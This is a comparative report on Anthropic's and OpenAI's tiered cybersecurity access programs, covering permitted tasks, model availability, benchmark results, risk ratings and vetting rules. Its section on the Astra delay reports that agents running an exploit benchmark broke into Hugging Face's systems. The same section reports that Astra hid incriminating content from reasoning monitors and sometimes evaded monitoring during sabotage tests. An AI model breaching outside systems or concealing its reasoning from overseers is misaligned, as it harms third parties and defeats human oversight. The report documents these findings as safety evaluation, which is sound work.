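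The tiers also overlap at the standard level. The November 21 page listed "security finding validation" as a routine application security task, and OpenAI recommends its models with ordinary safeguards for such work. Someone checking a warning from a code scanner might therefore need no approval, Blue approval or Red approval, depending on how far the check goes.

OpenAI has also changed which work each tier permits. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, a help page from before the Blue and Red tiers, put "vulnerability triaging and validation" at the middle level, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access. Blue took over most of that level's work, but its list now includes triage and not vulnerability validation. GPT-5.5 had written the proof of concept for the React flaw in OpenAI's example at that middle level. By November 21, OpenAI was describing proof-of-concept exploit development as work for Red.

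Threat hunting, which means searching a network for intruders who have not set off any alarm, moved in the opposite direction. The older page listed it with penetration testing and exploit development at the highest level, but the November 21 page classified it as defensive. The later classification makes more sense because a threat hunter normally examines the organization's own records and machines without attacking anything.

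The tiers are also ambiguous about searching for new flaws. In August, OpenAI listed "vulnerability discovery" under Blue and "vulnerability research" under Red. Discovery is usually part of research, so the difference is probably that a Blue member could look for a bug and report it, while a Red member could also study how to exploit it. OpenAI did not define either term in the announcement, and by November it had dropped discovery from Blue's list.

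Anthropic's published rules are therefore more permissive for a defender who needs to confirm a flaw. The difference matters more to an independent researcher, who normally cannot apply for Red, than to a company that can qualify for it. The researcher can validate vulnerabilities with Anthropic's Defense Access, but OpenAI's Blue may not cover that work unless it counts as triage or patch validation.

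A tier's task list also does not predict exactly which tasks a model will perform. GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue did very well on ExploitBench, although OpenAI assigns exploit development to Red. Members need the lists to know which work their approval covers, but they have to try a task to find out whether the model will help.

### Power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers

Anthropic reserves its Specialized Access tier for offensive testing of systems whose failure could affect many people. The company's examples are power grids, flight operating systems and the infrastructure banks use to transfer money to one another. Applicants must be authorized to test such systems and must explain which activities Red Team Access does not allow.

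These conditions exclude most organizations that run critical infrastructure. Security staff at an electricity company might investigate a suspicious login, analyze malware from an infected computer or check whether a newly announced flaw affects the company's equipment. Defense Access covers all of this, so the company would need broader access only if it also attacked its own systems.

Even an electricity company with its own red team would not automatically need Specialized Access, the highest tier. Anthropic's instructions for Red Team Access include provisions for critical infrastructure operators, so it evidently expects some of them to apply for that tier. A team that tests the company's office network and customer website could probably work at that level. The team might need Specialized Access if it wanted to test whether an intruder could take control of the grid itself and Red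 Team Access blocked the work.

A company's ordinary network may connect to the systems that run its equipment, so a test that begins with an employee's email account could end at the controls of a power station. Anthropic does not explain on its support page at what point such a test would require Specialized Access. It bans physical damage in every tier, so a tester could look for a route to the controls but could not use Claude to damage a generator.

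On October 8, two days after the CVP expansion, Anthropic introduced the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which is separate from the three tiers (Anthropic, 2026). The program provides models, on-site engineers and threat research to people who protect operational technology, the computers and devices that control physical equipment. It suits a water utility that needs help with its defenses and doesn't plan to run attacks against itself better than Specialized Access does.

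OpenAI has not published a tier reserved for critical infrastructure. A team authorized to test a power grid would presumably apply for Daybreak Red, as would a team testing an online shop. OpenAI considers the intended use when it reviews an application, so it may treat the two teams differently, but its public rules do not describe a separate procedure.

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the November 5 announcement of a new security model, does have a section on defending critical infrastructure. Johnson also reported that OpenAI had partnered with Dragos, which specializes in protecting operational technology.

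OpenAI has a smaller group within Red, made up of organizations with separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber. That approval controls access to a particular model, whereas Specialized Access is defined by the systems a team tests. A software company could in principle qualify for GPT-6 Cyber without any connection to power grids or banks.

### Plans, individuals and limits on users

Individuals can apply for Defense Access but not for Anthropic's two upper tiers. Freelance penetration testers therefore can't apply as individuals for Red Team Access, the tier that covers their main work. Anthropic accepts applications from small testing firms, so a freelancer with a registered business might be able to apply that way, but the requirements for those firms include at least two certified testers.

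OpenAI's rule is now similar. In August individuals could apply for either tier, but by November they could apply only for Blue, and Red was available to approved business and enterprise organizations. OpenAI says some individuals may have Red access as an exception, but they cannot apply for an exception directly.

Anthropic's tiers also depend on the customer's plan. As of early December:

- Defense Access is available on the Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise plans and through the API.
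- Red Team Access and Specialized Access are available only on Enterprise plans and through the API.
- The free plan does not include the CVP.

A company on a Team plan would have to set up an Enterprise or Claude Console account before applying to do offensive work. Customers can also get all three tiers through the major cloud providers, though Amazon Bedrock currently requires an exemption from data retention. Third-party products built on Claude, such as coding tools, can offer Defense Access and Red Team Access, but not Specialized Access.

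OpenAI does not publish a comparable breakdown of plans by tier. Individuals need an eligible paid plan for Blue. Organizations apply through their ChatGPT and Codex workspace or their API account, and approval through one also counts for the other. Governments apply through a separate form.

In its upper tiers, Anthropic allows an organization up to 75 approved users for Red Team Access and up to 25 for Specialized Access. Defense Access has no default limit for organizations, but an individual's approval covers only that person.

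Administrators count toward the limits in Claude Console, so an organization with ten of them would have 65 places left in Red Team Access and 15 in Specialized Access. In both tiers, the organization may add only members of the team it named in its application.

Seventy-five places should be plenty for most in-house red teams, but a large security consultancy could run out. The limit of 25 could be tight for former Glasswing members, which include some of the world's largest technology companies. Anthropic says their existing access continues under the old terms as they move to Specialized Access for newer models, but it lists no exception to the user limit for them.

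Anthropic treats a company's Claude and Claude Console accounts as separate organizations, and each needs its own application. The published limits could therefore apply to each account separately, which would let a large company get more places by applying from several. Anthropic does not address this case.

OpenAI publishes no user caps for Blue or Red. Its troubleshooting guide refers to an organization's "approved user list", which suggests that OpenAI may agree with some customers on who can have access. OpenAI has limited how many organizations can use GPT-6 Cyber at first, but it has not disclosed the limit.

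## Which models each tier opens

Anthropic gives all CVP members the same models and varies only the safeguards. At OpenAI, a member's tier determines both which models they can use and how often those models refuse requests. The difference is largest for independent researchers. With Defense Access, they can use Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic considers its most capable model for cybersecurity. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue gives them none of the company's specialized models, and its newest general-purpose models have the same safeguards for them as for the public.

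### Anthropic's shared list and the public Fable models

As of early December 2026, Anthropic includes four models in every CVP tier: Claude Mythos 5.2, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Mythos 5.2 was not on the list when Anthropic announced the three tiers on October 6, but the company promised then that each tier would include later models.

The list starts with these versions, so it seems to leave out Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, which the original program covered. A team whose tools run on one of those models may have to switch to a newer one to benefit from its tier.

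Customers who use Claude through a cloud provider wait longer for Mythos. Their access starts about five business days after approval. Those with a committed contract must also fill in a form and accept a private offer in the provider's marketplace.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are "the same underlying model", according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic offers Fable to the public, with safeguards that block or limit risky work, and Mythos to vetted organizations and researchers. This arrangement began in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 automatically redirected certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 kept most of the same blocks on dual-use work but began to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code, according to its system card, the safety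 report Anthropic published with the model.

Fable is not on the CVP list, presumably because a member who wants the same model with fewer blocks can use Mythos. Outside the restricted areas, the two should perform almost identically. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. It reports only the Mythos score for cybersecurity tests, so the results do not show how much Fable's safeguards hinder a defender.

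Exploit development still requires Red Team Access, so the tiers differ in capability even though they share a list of models. The advantage of Defense Access over public access is that members can use the strongest model with fewer interruptions for permitted work such as malware analysis.

### OpenAI's line-up by tier

OpenAI divides its models into mainline models, which are for general use, and cyber-specialized models. OpenAI listed these arrangements in late November 2026:

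| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
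| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Existing users only |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | All Red organizations |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Separate approval |

Blue therefore makes no difference on any mainline model newer than GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI added those two to its Astra system card on September 22, so by late November the newest models on which Blue reduced refusals were about two months old.

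A malware analyst with Blue access, for example, can use GPT-6.2 Astra, but turning on Daybreak will not relax that model's safeguards, and the model may stop partway through an analysis. OpenAI suggests switching to a model that supports Blue, such as GPT-6 Sol, which is older but refuses less often. She might use GPT-6.2 Astra for ordinary programming and GPT-6 Sol for malware analysis. Her employer could also apply for Red, although OpenAI intends that tier for offensive work, which she does not do.

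OpenAI originally planned to give Blue members access to Astra's advanced cyber capabilities. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, said that a small group of testers would get them first and that access through Blue would follow. In late November OpenAI was still working on this and gave no date. By then it had also released the GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models with the same restriction.

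The separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber may be temporary. OpenAI plans to extend the model to all Red customers, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Organizations that still use GPT-5.5-Cyber through the API have until February 1, 2027 to replace it.

How a customer connects can narrow the choice further. For Amazon Bedrock, OpenAI lists only GPT-5.6 Sol for Blue and only GPT-5.6 Cyber for Red. Developers who want reduced refusals on GPT-6.1 Terra must use OpenAI's Responses API, because the older Chat Completions interface always applies the standard safeguards to that model.

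### Specialized models and general models with relaxed filters

OpenAI makes its cyber-specialized models by training general-purpose models further. It built GPT-5.6-Cyber from GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6 Cyber from GPT-6 Astra. The additional training for GPT-5.6-Cyber was meant to make the model refuse less and to make it better at tasks such as finding zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about.

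Anthropic instead relaxes the filters around a general-purpose model. Mythos is closed to the public, like GPT-5.6 Cyber, but Fable uses the same underlying model, so Mythos is not a specialized model in this sense.

The further training greatly reduced refusals, as the August completion rates showed. Its effect on skill was much less consistent. OpenAI compared GPT-5.6-Cyber with GPT-5.6 Sol on four other tests:

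- ExploitGym checks whether an agent can turn a known vulnerability into an exploit that runs code of the attacker's choosing. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better, though SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) described its lead as slight. (SiliconANGLE calls the test ExploitGym2, apparently because a footnote number follows the name in OpenAI's post.)
- In a test of new flaws in open-source software, each model had to find a flaw, demonstrate its worst possible effect and judge its severity correctly. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better here too.
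- In a test of finding vulnerabilities and reporting them, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI believes the reason is that it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports.
- On ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol's lead narrowed when OpenAI raised the limit from 300 turns to 600.

The result for reports matters to defenders because people have to understand a flaw before they can fix it. A team could use GPT-5.6-Cyber to build the demonstration and GPT-5.6 Sol to write the report, but it would then have to manage two models.

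Specialized models have other drawbacks. GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason longer than GPT-5.6 Sol, so it uses more tokens, the short pieces of text that AI companies usually charge for. It also came later: OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.6 on July 9 and introduced the Cyber version on August 10. For GPT-6 the gap was longer, from September 3 to November 5. A security team that relies on specialized models will often be a month or two behind the general release.

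A general model with relaxed filters avoids that delay and keeps its other skills, but it still has the refusals it learned in training.

OpenAI may have found a way around this trade-off. It trained Astra so that the company can make the model's refusals stricter for accounts it considers high-risk. The same weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can then produce a refusal for one user and an answer for another. OpenAI has not explained how it reduces Astra's refusals for Red members, but a similar adjustment in the opposite direction would achieve this without a separate model.

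### How the newest models compare

CyScenarioBench is the closest thing to a common measure. It tests whether a model can plan and carry out a long attack from start to finish, recovering from failed steps. Irregular, which tests AI models for offensive security skills, used it to evaluate Astra with OpenAI's cooperation. The table combines the results in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* with those Anthropic published for Mythos 5.2.

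| Model | CyScenarioBench score | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 76.3% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5, without safeguards | 67.6% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 61.7% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 61% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | Irregular |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | Irregular |

Anthropic notes that each lab's scores come from different tasks, and one lab's tasks may be harder. These scores therefore do not show that Mythos 5.2 is 15 points better than GPT-6 Cyber. Comparisons between models from the same company are more reliable.

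Opus 5.5 without safeguards beat Mythos 5.1 on at least two tests, so CVP members can't assume that every Mythos model is stronger than every Opus model. On one of them, CVE Rediscovery, Opus 5.5 scored 81.3%, Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3%, and Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%. A CVE is an entry in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities, so the test presumably involves finding such flaws again. Anyone can use Opus 5.5 with its ordinary safeguards, but only vetted users can use Mythos 5.1.

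GPT-6 Cyber scored only about two points higher than Astra on CyScenarioBench. If both models faced the same tasks, specialized training added little on this test, and most of the benefit to a Red member might come from fewer refusals, as with the first GPT-5.5-Cyber. But CyScenarioBench measures skill at long attacks on networks more than the vulnerability research OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to do.

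OpenAI's figures for that kind of research are much higher for GPT-6 Cyber than for its earlier models. According to Bot Mutiny, GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in Linux and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same testing software. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1%. These comparisons are with the previous generation, so they reflect both the improvement from GPT-5.6 to Astra and the effect of the specialized training.

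Irregular's other main test, FrontierCyber, comes closer to real attacks. It gives the model current software or hardware and a goal, with no planted flaw and no prepared route. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

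Astra solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones, so the difficulty ratings are only a rough guide. On a set of smaller tasks, it succeeded every time at vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it scored 52% at evading detection, about the same as the older model's 51%. Defenders may therefore still have a fair chance of noticing an intrusion by an attacker who uses such a model.

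The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. According to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), a newer version of Mythos Preview completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts in May and another, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before, and the new version also outperformed GPT-5.5. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, so these figures probably understate the capabilities now available to CVP members.

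### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two cybersecurity levels that affect release, High and Critical. In the 2025 version of the framework, a model counted as High if it removed existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. The Critical level, as OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes it, requires a model to meet one of two conditions:

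- It can find zero-days of all severity levels in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish when given only a general goal.

In December 2025, well before its models reached High, OpenAI said in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it was already planning as though each new model could reach that level. Its models' score on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles solved by finding a hidden piece of text, had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November.

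Reports disagree about which model did so first. Fortune (2026) names February's GPT-5.3-Codex, as Altman did, and adds that it was the first model OpenAI had directly trained to identify vulnerabilities. OpenAI's September account also dates its first High model to February. The confusion probably comes from GPT-5.4, released on March 5. The headline of a news summary titled *GPT-5.4 System Card* calls it the first OpenAI model with built-in cyber protections, but the article says it was the first *general-purpose* model with them. GPT-5.3-Codex was a coding model, so it could still have come first overall.

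By July, OpenAI was routinely treating its models as High. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies that level to all three GPT-5.6 models, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. GPT-5.6-Cyber also stayed at High because its gains on specialized tasks were not large enough for Critical.

Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical. It got a perfect score on ExploitBench in OpenAI's tests, but the company worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine disclosed between June and August. Astra again far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol and used fewer tokens. OpenAI ran these tests with Daybreak Blue access to Astra, which Blue customers still could not get in late November.

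Human experts then tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. In the browser, the model found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that escaped the sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. In the operating system, it found a way for an ordinary user to gain full control.

Irregular was more cautious than OpenAI, finding that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". This does not directly contradict OpenAI's rating, because Irregular and OpenAI used different targets and the Critical definition does not require success against every strong defense. But the definition depends on words such as "many" and "hardened", so a company could reasonably have placed Astra above or below the Critical threshold.

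### The Astra delay

OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and announced this the next day. It paused internal Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements. On August 10, Axios reported that OpenAI was delaying the release because Astra had reached critical hacking abilities. This went slightly beyond the evidence at the time, since OpenAI had not yet confirmed the Critical rating. OpenAI confirmed it on September 1 and acknowledged that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release.

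Some of the disruption came from a separate incident, in which OpenAI agents running ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to make its own systems more secure. It held back certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer and restarted one of them on August 28.

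OpenAI released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the first announcement and two days after confirming the rating. The company has not said when it originally planned to release the model, so the length of the delay is unknown.

OpenAI thus released the model to the public despite its Critical rating, which required stronger safeguards during development as well as at release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored all its tool use for misaligned behavior and required new versions to pass an alignment test before wider internal use. It also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

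One of these safeguards, OpenAI's monitoring of the model's written reasoning, has a known weakness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks and evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules in general, and considered the safeguards sufficient for release.

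Access to a model depends on how readily it will help with an attack, not on its rating. OpenAI rates both Astra and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, but anyone can use Astra with the standard safeguards, while even a Red organization needs separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

### How Anthropic decides what to release

Anthropic's equivalent framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set formal thresholds in 2025 for help with weapons of mass destruction and for automated AI research, but none for cyberattacks. When Anthropic restricted Mythos in 2026, it cited the model's abilities and the state of its safeguards as the reasons, and did not name a level comparable to Critical.

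On June 2, Anthropic wrote that general release of Mythos-class models would require highly robust safeguards against cyber misuse, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later, it released Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic had described the difficulty as making safeguards both strong and precise, and it could probably release Fable 5 because it accepted less precision by setting a wide safety margin.

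Anthropic has no published cyber threshold, so outsiders have less to check its decisions against. Irregular's results could be compared with OpenAI's definition, though they were not conclusive. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April without a formal rating, four months before OpenAI first said that one of its models might be Critical.

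## How applicants are vetted

Anthropic and OpenAI both start by checking a government photo ID. For offensive work, Anthropic publishes a fairly detailed list of the evidence it wants. OpenAI names the factors it considers but doesn't explain what evidence would satisfy it.

### Applying to Anthropic

An applicant to the CVP signs in to Anthropic's Verification Portal and chooses business or individual verification. The choice matters because individuals can get only Defense Access, the lowest tier. As of early December 2026, Anthropic accepts one application per organization, and an owner of its Claude account or an administrator of its Claude Console account has to submit it. The application has these steps:

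1. The applicant proves their identity.
2. An organization also gives its legal name, address and business registration number.
3. The applicant describes their security work and how they will use Claude.
4. The organization confirms that it has the security controls its tier requires.
5. Applicants for the two upper tiers provide further evidence.
6. The applicant accepts the terms and submits the application, and cannot change or cancel it afterward.

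An outside company, Persona Identities, runs the identity check. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, applicants need an original passport, driver's license or national identity card. Persona does not accept photocopies, scans, digital licenses, student cards or temporary paper IDs. Applicants may also have to take a live selfie. Persona keeps the images. Anthropic can view them through Persona's system, for example to review an appeal, but says it does not store copies. Applicants whose check fails because of a blurry photo can try again several times and then contact Anthropic.

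Anthropic's December instructions for Defense Access do not require certificates or examples of past work. The process was a little more demanding in September, before the tiers existed. Van de Meer, the administrator who applied after a block on Opus 5.5, also had to provide evidence that anyone could check, so he used his blog and public profiles. Anthropic's Safeguards team then reviewed his application. Individuals applying now would be sensible to include similar links in the description of their work, though the instructions do not require them.

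### Evidence for Red Team Access

Red Team Access, the tier for offensive work, requires evidence that depends on the kind of applicant. Anthropic listed these requirements in early December:

| Applicant | Evidence |
|---|---|
| In-house red team | Proof of the organization's security program; the team's name, lead and approximate size; confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance; one proof of skill |
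| Cybersecurity or testing firm | One of these, in the firm's own name: the right to assign CVE numbers; full membership in FIRST, an international association of incident response teams; a recent credit for finding a CVE; an accreditation such as CREST, CHECK or FedRAMP 3PAO |
| Smaller testing firm with none of those | All of these: a business registration at least one year old; public information about its testing services; two testers with offensive security certifications; a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months |
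| Government red team | The same as an in-house team, without proof of a security program |

An in-house team can prove its company's security program with the cybersecurity section of the latest annual report, or with a paid bug bounty program that has run for at least a year. It can also use a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 Type II report, both issued by outside auditors. Operators of critical infrastructure can instead cite a security obligation that applies to their sector, and must also show their listing in the sector's registry.

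The team can prove its skill by naming members who hold certifications such as OSCP or GPEN, which require a penetration testing exam. Published research, conference talks or a redacted internal test report also count.

To meet Anthropic's requirements, a firm needs either one recent CVE credit or four other kinds of proof. A very small firm could therefore meet them with credit for a single flaw. The credit must be in the firm's name, so one that names only an employee would probably not count. Anthropic warns that meeting the requirements for a category does not guarantee approval.

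Anthropic asks for evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry or certification directory. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. If no public link exists, the applicant should upload the full, dated document. The name on the evidence must match the person or organization applying.

### Review times and rejections

In October, Anthropic aimed to respond to every application within seven business days and placed each applicant in the highest tier that the information supported. By early December, applicants chose a tier, and Anthropic had separate targets:

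| Tier | Target |
|---|---|
| Defense Access | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Two weeks, currently longer because of high demand |
| Specialized Access | None |

Anthropic has not said how much longer Red Team reviews are taking. An applicant who qualifies for a lower tier gets it during the review, so a red team can use Defense Access while it waits. This helps with tasks such as malware analysis but not with most of the work the team applied to do.

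Rejected applicants can apply again after seven days, and Anthropic recommends doing so if their circumstances have changed or they have better evidence. The original CVP had an appeal form, but the December instructions do not include one. People whose identity check fails can still ask Anthropic to review it.

### The joint review with the US government

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, but does not name the agency or publish the standard for approval. It also does not say who makes the final decision when Anthropic and the government disagree.

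The Commerce Department is the most likely participant because it issued the June 12 order that led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the order blocked foreign governments, companies and individuals from using the models. Fortune (2026) attributed the order to fears that users could get around the models' safeguards.

Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that appropriate safeguards were in place and that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 (quoted in Gold, *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model*). The department withdrew the remaining controls on June 30. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that Anthropic was expected to reactivate both models.

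Even then, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to selected US-based organizations that the federal government had approved, according to SecurityWeek's *Trump Administration Lifts Restrictions on Anthropic's Claude Models After Cybersecurity Alarm*. So the government was still approving organizations after the department had stopped requiring an export license. The current review may rest on a similar understanding, but neither Anthropic nor the government has published the terms. Another agency, perhaps one with more expertise in protecting infrastructure, could also take part.

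In October, Anthropic said it was working with the government to make more organizations eligible, both in the United States and abroad. This suggests that the government influences how many organizations can join, and that foreign ones are not excluded on principle. Former Glasswing members did not need new approval for the models available at the time, but Anthropic did not promise the same for later models.

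The US government has also been involved in choosing OpenAI's customers. In June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and officials were to approve access customer by customer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reported this, citing The Information's account of remarks Altman made to employees. The arrangement covered the initial release of a general-purpose model. OpenAI's November help pages on Daybreak Red and GPT-6 Cyber do not mention government review.

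### Eligibility by country and customer

Anthropic's October support page gave several reasons why it might reject an organization. Some were predictable: its main business might fall outside defense, or Anthropic might be unable to confirm what it does. Anthropic also considered three risks that an honest applicant may not be able to do much about:

- **The legal environment.** Anthropic considered the laws and regulations where the organization operates, as well as the risk that someone could divert the capabilities to another use.
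- **Compelled access.** A government might force an organization to hand over its access or use it on the government's behalf.
- **The final customer.** Anthropic was more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because those organizations might pass on the capabilities or put them to other uses.

Anthropic did not list any countries, so a security company with an excellent record could still be rejected because of where it is based, and it could not find this out before applying. Anthropic was cautious about organizations whose main customers were military or police, but it did not ban them. A company that mostly protects banks but has one police contract would presumably have had less trouble than a specialist military contractor.

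By December 2, the page no longer listed these factors, and Anthropic has not said whether it still uses them. The December version includes requirements for government red teams, so working for a government does not rule out Red Team Access. If the October policy still applies, a private company whose main customer is an army could face extra scrutiny, even though the army's own red team would have a published route into the program.

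OpenAI publishes even less about where Daybreak is available. As of late November, it said that Daybreak was not available in every region and that it might add more, but it did not list the regions or say why it excluded some.

### Applying to OpenAI as an individual

Individuals can apply only for Daybreak Blue and must be at least 18. As of November 21, OpenAI required them to secure their account, including with a physical security key, before verifying their identity. After that, they set up the key for Daybreak and check whether OpenAI has approved them.

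None of these steps requires proof that the applicant works in security. *Part 1 OpenAI Daybreak Explained*, a practitioner's guide published by jakubfras in August, likewise describes the individual route as identity verification. OpenAI says it may ask for more information during a review, including about the applicant's cybersecurity work. Completing every step does not guarantee approval, so OpenAI evidently considers something besides the ID, but applicants cannot see what.

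A security researcher at a large company had joined Anthropic's CVP immediately and wanted access to OpenAI's program for personal research. OpenAI also used Persona, and the identity check succeeded. But the researcher reported in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, that OpenAI kept replying that it could not verify their identity or that the account was ineligible. A colleague on the same team got in after a few tries on different devices.

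The researcher suspected a bug, possibly caused by having first applied through the organizational route by mistake. OpenAI's support staff replied that they could neither override the decision nor explain it. The researcher therefore could not tell whether the rejection came from a bug or from a reason OpenAI would not disclose.

In August, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals. By late November, applicants could try again if the verification page offered them another attempt, but OpenAI support still could not change a result or describe the checks behind it. OpenAI gives no target for how long a review takes.

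OpenAI also removed access from some individual Blue members after correcting what it called a technical issue in its verification process. It apologized and required the affected members to apply again under the current rules. OpenAI did not explain the issue, but the removals suggest that the system had approved people without checking them properly.

### Applying to OpenAI as an organization

As of November 30, any employee could start an organization's application, but an administrator had to approve and submit it.

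OpenAI may ask about the organization's cybersecurity capabilities, the defensive work it plans to do and the account it will use. It may also request "verification or trust information", which it does not define. Its decision depends on four main factors:

- whether it can verify the applicant's identity and trustworthiness
- the risks
- the intended use
- how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly

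The last factor probably favors the maintainer of a widely used program over a small company that wants to protect only itself. Buying other OpenAI products does not guarantee approval.

OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, an application form for organizations, first asks whether the applicant is a government entity or directly supports government work. A private contractor therefore has to disclose when its application concerns a government project. OpenAI does not explain how the answer affects its decision.

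OpenAI requires "stronger verification" for Daybreak Red. GPT-6 Cyber needs its own approval, for which OpenAI also checks the organization's security setup. OpenAI has not published a list of acceptable certificates, a minimum company age or a required number of qualified testers for either approval.

OpenAI's approach prevents dishonest applicants from collecting the right documents in advance, and it gives capable teams without formal qualifications a chance to persuade a reviewer. But applicants cannot tell whether they are likely to qualify, and outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI treats similar organizations alike. Anthropic's list makes both judgments easier, at least for Red Team Access.

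### Four applicants

The table applies the rules of late November and early December to four hypothetical applicants. Entries marked "inferred" go beyond what the companies have published.

| Applicant | Anthropic: route and proof | OpenAI: route and proof |
|---|---|---|
| Lone bug bounty hunter | Defense Access as an individual, with photo ID and a description of the work; links to past findings would help (inferred) | Blue as an individual, with photo ID and a physical security key; perhaps no proof of past work (inferred) |
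| Hospital security team | Defense Access as a business, with registration details and the applicant's ID | Blue as an organization, with a description of the team and its work |
| Three-person testing firm without accreditation | Red Team Access under the small-firm rules, then separate approval for client work | Red as an organization, with unspecified stronger verification; perhaps the partner program for client work (inferred) |
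| Team authorized to test interbank transfers | Specialized Access, with proof of authorization and an account of what Red Team Access blocks; probably the Red Team evidence too (inferred) | Red as an organization, and GPT-6 Cyber if needed; proof of authorization (inferred) |

A bug bounty hunter should have little trouble joining Anthropic's program. Anthropic treats independent bounty research as internal use, which requires no second approval. Problems are more likely later, when a company asks for a working exploit, because Defense Access does not cover building one. Registering a business would help only if the new firm had a CVE credit or one of the other proofs in its own name, because a one-person firm cannot meet the small-firm rules.

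At OpenAI, the hunter could fail the identity check without learning why, as the researcher on the forum did. Even after approval, the hunter would not have access to exploit development.

Both programs are meant to help applicants like the hospital, so its most likely problems are administrative. A security analyst might try to apply instead of the account's administrator, or the hospital might apply from its Claude account when its software uses Claude Console. Approval for a Claude account does not carry over to Claude Console, or the reverse.

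A public hospital might have to use OpenAI's separate form for governments, though OpenAI does not say what counts as a government entity. Cost may be as big an obstacle as vetting. Nonprofits and operators of critical infrastructure can register for a share of the $1 billion in subsidized access that OpenAI plans to provide over six months.

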